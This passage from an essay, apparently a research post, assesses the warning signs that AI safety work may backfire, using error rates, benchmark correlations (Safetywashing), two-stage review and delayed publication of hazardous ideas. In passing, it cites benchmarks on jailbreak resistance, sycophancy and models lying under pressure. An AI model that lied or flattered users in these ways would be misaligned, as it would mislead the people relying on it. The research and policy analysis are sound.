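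Someone can therefore share the speed-averse view and still reject Habryka's label. If they accept Christiano's figures and his opinion of the benefits, they would conclude that RLHF did not reverse. The three-sign rule then has a false-alarm rate of 40% (2 of 5) and a precision of 50% (2 of 4). The disagreement is about facts as well as values, so people who agree on how bad faster AI would be may still get different results from the same ten cases.

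### Three cases without a label

MIRI's policy, the pause pledge and the capability tests could each have received either label. Trying every combination of these labels shows how much the three-sign rule's results depend on them.

| | Speed-averse view | Speed-neutral view |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 75% to 100% | 0% to 100%, or undefined |
| False-alarm rate | 20% to 50% | 50% to 67% |
| Precision | 50% to 83% | 0% to 33% |

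The two ranges for precision do not overlap, so on these labels precision depends more on the choice of view than on all three missing outcomes. On the speed-neutral view, the hit rate depends entirely on the missing outcomes.

The two views differ less when actions are scored with probabilities. Suppose a judge gives each action labelled as a reversal an 80% chance of having reversed, each action labelled as harmless a 10% chance, and each unlabelled action a 50% chance. These figures are rough guesses, but they allow all ten actions to count. The three-sign rule's precision is then 58% on the speed-averse view and 23% on the speed-neutral view, instead of 75% and zero. The likelihood ratios are about 1.9 and 1.1, so a flag is modestly informative on the speed-averse view and nearly worthless on the speed-neutral view.

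All three unlabelled cases have the false-security sign, probably not by coincidence. False security does harm by leading people to skip precautions, and a law that nobody proposed leaves no traces, unlike a published training method, which shows up in the products that use it. Dropping the cases that are hard to judge therefore removes most of the evidence about this sign, which applies to only one labelled action, RLHF.

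Better evidence could settle some of these cases. MIRI could show its old private results to reviewers who know what AI companies have since discovered, and the reviewers could say whether any of those results would have been new or useful in 2018. Officials who worked on AI policy between 2023 and 2026 could say whether they held back from regulation because companies had promised to pause. The capability tests are harder to judge, because we would need to know what the same models would have done outside a test and who would have noticed.

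## Narrower warning signs and what they miss

All ten actions in the trial scoring had at least one of the six warning signs, so having at least one didn't help identify which actions would backfire. Stricter conditions, a measurement, a second check or a time limit on secrecy could make false alarms rarer or less harmful, but each misses some cases where safety work backfires.

### Requiring size and evidence

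The former Conjecture researcher who complained about untested claims of danger thinks people should call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

- It advances capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- The machine learning community doesn't already know about it.
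- It is purely about capabilities and has no use in safety.

By contrast, people who think nearly every AI idea is dangerous to spread would withhold any idea that doesn't help alignment more than capabilities. They would do this even when the effect is small, because many small effects add up.

Suppose a researcher works out how a small language model keeps track of who "she" refers to in a story. Her method helps others check what a model is doing, and it also suggests a change that makes training 0.5% cheaper. She has tried the change only on small models.

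Under the four conditions, she can publish, because although the result is new, the saving is small, nobody has shown that it works at scale, and the method has a use in safety. Under the opposite rule, she should almost certainly keep quiet. Its supporters give interpretability as an example of research that OpenAI would use to build dangerous AI sooner. They also suspect that alignment researchers need other people's insights less than capabilities researchers do, because they expect people who choose alignment to be more rational. That is a weak reason to withhold a result that alignment researchers don't have yet.

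The direction of a small effect is also the hardest to judge. If the typical error in the researcher's estimate is ten times as large as the effect, she will get the direction right only about 54% of the time. A size threshold keeps her from acting on such unreliable estimates, but it also means she misses small harms that add up. Twenty results that each made training 0.5% cheaper would together cut its cost by almost 10%, and she would flag none of them.

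The fourth condition misses much more. A sign reversal starts with an action meant to reduce risk, so nearly all research that could reverse has some use in safety. Suppose the researcher had confirmed on a large model that her change cut the cost of training by 30%. Her method would still have a use in safety, so she could publish. For the same reason, RLHF would not have been flagged in 2017. The former Conjecture researcher probably didn't intend this, since he also said that anyone who finds a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep it secret. A better fourth condition would be that the idea is likely to do more harm than good, although people would then have to estimate both.

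Requiring proof at scale also means that an untested idea counts as safe to publish, even if it would have worked. Few safety researchers can afford to test an idea on a large model, and the test is itself capabilities work.

A rule that requires several conditions at once will miss many harmful ideas. Suppose each of four conditions independently holds for 80% of harmful ideas and 40% of harmless ones. All four then hold for 41% of the harmful ideas and under 3% of the harmless ones. If 10% of all ideas are harmful, 64% of the ideas the rule flags are harmful, but it misses 59% of the harmful ones.

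### Measuring the overlap with capability

Researchers can measure how closely safety and capabilities go together, instead of asking whether safety work could help capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They recorded 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined them into one capability score for each model, giving more weight to the tests that best captured the differences between models. (This score is the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.) They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark.

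A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always scores as safer, and −100% means it always scores as less safe. Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
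| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They warn that a company can make a model more capable, report a better score on a safety benchmark that correlates with capability, and present this as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

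A planner could turn this into a warning sign by flagging any project whose main benchmark has a correlation above, say, 60%. This would flag work that aims at higher MT-Bench scores, including much of the work on RLHF, and clear most work on jailbreaks. But the study did not cover interpretability, so the planner couldn't use the sign to assess the researcher's result about "she". The sign also couldn't be used for founding a company or lobbying for a law, because neither has a benchmark.

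A more serious problem is that the correlation shows whether more capable models get better safety scores, not whether safety work makes models more capable, which is what capability spillover means. A high correlation is therefore better evidence that the work is unnecessary than that it will backfire. Ren and colleagues mainly use it this way, advising safety researchers to skip problems that larger models will probably solve and work on the rest.

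Measuring a safety method's effect on a model's general ability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended, is closer to what a planner needs. This would catch a method that directly makes the model smarter, but miss one that makes the model easier to sell and so helps fund the next model. Much of the argument over RLHF was about this kind of indirect effect.

Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the study authors' online summary, raised other objections. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could be correlated without either causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for biosecurity could become positive. Researchers could also get a low correlation by choosing which models to include. One author agreed that the correlations are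 not causal, depend on the choice of models and may not persist, but defended them as a starting point for deciding what to work on.

Later research supports some of these doubts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Across the first nine models tested, the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge. Across 20 models, that correlation fell to 0.16, but a score that also counted the unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. A planner could flag or clear the same benchmark by changing the models or the scoring method.

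The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found more mixed results. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same label, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. These findings held for models from before and after October 2024, which is some evidence that such patterns can last. But a shared scoring format, such as having another AI model grade the answers, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, so part of any correlation may come from how researchers built the test.

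Even a reliable correlation would not show how dangerous a model is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that lets a model tutor someone in chemistry can also help someone build a weapon, so safety depends on who uses the model and how. Careful design can still separate some kinds of safety from ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured whether models lie under pressure separately from whether their beliefs are correct, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

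### Using a flag to start a second check

A broad warning sign does less damage if flagged actions get a closer look instead of a veto. Suppose 10% of 2,000 planned actions would backfire. A quick first check has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 70%. A more careful second check of only the flagged actions has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Suppose the two checks make independent mistakes.

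| | Reversals | Harmless actions | Share that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Flagged by the first check | 180 | 1,260 | 12.5% |
| Flagged by both checks | 144 | 189 | 43% |

A flag from the first check alone raises the chance of a reversal only from 10% to 12.5%. By the earlier decision rule, that flag justifies stopping only if the harm from a reversal is more than seven times the benefit of success. When both checks raise a flag, the harm need only be 1.3 times the benefit. Requiring both flags also reduces the number of harmless actions the planner stops from 1,260 to 189.

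Together, the two checks miss 56 of 200 reversals, or 28%. The first check misses 20, and the second wrongly removes the flag from another 36. A second check can only remove flags, so adding one cannot raise the hit rate.

The first check is so broad that it may be simpler to skip it. Applied alone to all 2,000 actions, the second check would catch 160 reversals with a precision of 37%. That is 16 more reversals than using both checks would catch, but it would require 560 additional careful reviews, or 35 per extra reversal, and would wrongly flag another 81 harmless actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how bad a reversal would be.

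The checks may not be independent either. If the same people do both, or the second reviewers share the first ones' fears, both checks will tend to be wrong about the same actions. In the worst case, the first check also flags all 270 harmless actions that the second would wrongly flag. If the number of hits stayed the same, precision would fall from 43% to 35%, slightly worse than using the second check alone. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as a literature search or an experiment, not just another opinion about what might go wrong.

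NeurIPS has for years used a two-stage check for ethical problems in general. Reviewers flag papers that worry them, and ethics specialists then look at those papers. In 2022 reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers but named no particular type of problem for 115 of them. NeurIPS reports that 103 of those 115 had no apparent issue, so at least 103 of the 419 flags, or nearly a quarter, were false alarms. Reviewers also missed some papers with clear problems, which the organisers found by searching for terms such as "facial recognition". A planner could similarly send a few unflagged actions to the second check to see what the first one misses.

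The second stage is feasible at NeurIPS because the first flags few papers. According to NeurIPS (2023), reviewers flagged 4.37% of submissions in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023, far below 70%. The specialists also need the right knowledge. In 2021, NeurIPS had 92 ethics reviewers with expertise in discrimination and bias for 34 flagged papers, but only 13 with expertise in legal compliance for 28 papers.

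Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. A board with members from the technical safety, governance and security teams would skim each paper, clear most and fully review the rest. At the publication rates of the time, they expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review, so the board would not be overloaded. They also acknowledged that board members might be afraid to object to a paper their bosses were excited about. In that case, the board would clear the papers the company most wants to publish, some of which could be the most useful to its competitors.

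### Secrecy with an end date

A second check doesn't reveal what would have happened to the ideas it stops. If researchers instead withhold an idea for a fixed period, they eventually see the outcome.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers write up a risky finding and store it in an encrypted private archive, with the date and a note explaining why they held it back. They publish it once another team publishes something similar, and may also publish it after a set time if nobody does. The date helps them claim credit, much as Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram to prove he had discovered it first. However, the two teams may still have to share the credit, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Useful safety results may also come out later, though researchers could appeal for an exemption for these.

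The set time matters because rediscovery mostly confirms ideas that work, whereas an end date would also reveal the failures. But under this scheme, researchers may leave an idea in the archive when the time is up. A stricter version would publish it unless somebody gave a new reason for secrecy. That would stop false alarms from lasting for years, though it could also release a dangerous idea because nobody objected in time.

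Delay doesn't remove all the harm from a dangerous idea. Let d be the share of the benefit that the delay loses and e the share of the harm that it prevents. With p, B and H as before, withholding for the fixed period is better than publishing immediately when

p > dB / (dB + eH).

Suppose H is twice B and a delay loses 30% of the benefit. If the delay prevents half of the harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 23%. If it prevents only a tenth, the chance has to be above 60%. A delay might prevent half of the harm if it gives people time to build a defence, but much less if a company can use the idea just as well next year.

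A withheld idea that has no effect when it comes out in 2028 might still have sped up AI if it had come out in 2026, because companies could have found something better by 2028. Counting it as a false alarm would make the warning sign look worse than it was. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing down what harm they expect, and how soon, when they withhold an idea. If they expected a company to adopt the idea within a year and no company has found a use for it two years later, that is some evidence that they misjudged it.

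In the meantime, a small group can share the idea and look for mistakes, as Conjecture's private projects allowed. People will share more if they trust the others to keep quiet, but nobody wants to promise lifelong silence about an idea they might have had anyway. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes keeping an idea secret if the person who told you considers it dangerous, and a comment on it adds a time limit. If you would have found the idea yourself a week later, you would have to keep it secret for only that week. Another commenter worried about having to obey anyone who thinks "everything under the sun" is dangerous, but under the rule only the person who told you the idea can ask for secrecy. It is hard to guess how long you would have taken to find an idea, and people who want to publish will be tempted to guess low.

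### When a broad sign is still right

A broad warning sign is reasonable when it leads only to a quick check. If capability spillover flags 70% of a group's papers and each flag leads to ten minutes of searching the literature, the group loses little time and may find that some of the dangerous ideas are already in textbooks. The same sign would be much too broad if each flag led to a month's delay.

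A broad sign can also justify stopping when the possible harm is extreme. With the first check above and no second check available, 12.5% of flagged actions reverse, compared with 3.6% of unflagged ones. A planner should therefore take only the unflagged actions if the harm is between 7 and 27 times the benefit, all actions if the harm is smaller than that, and no actions if it is larger. But the planner still needs a reason to think the harm would be that large.

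In this example, vetoing every action flagged by the first check is never the best policy if the second check is available. About 3.3% of the flagged actions that the second check clears would reverse, slightly less than the 3.6% of actions that were never flagged. If the unflagged actions are safe enough to take, so are the cleared ones.

It makes sense to finish the second check before a release that can't be undone. For example, a company should wait to publish the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons, even if the first warning is weak. If the company can withdraw the model later, it has more reason to start with a limited release and watch how people use it, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-2. Irreversibility alone is still a poor reason to stop, because publishing any paper is irreversible. It is more useful for deciding how carefully to check an action that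 already has another warning sign.
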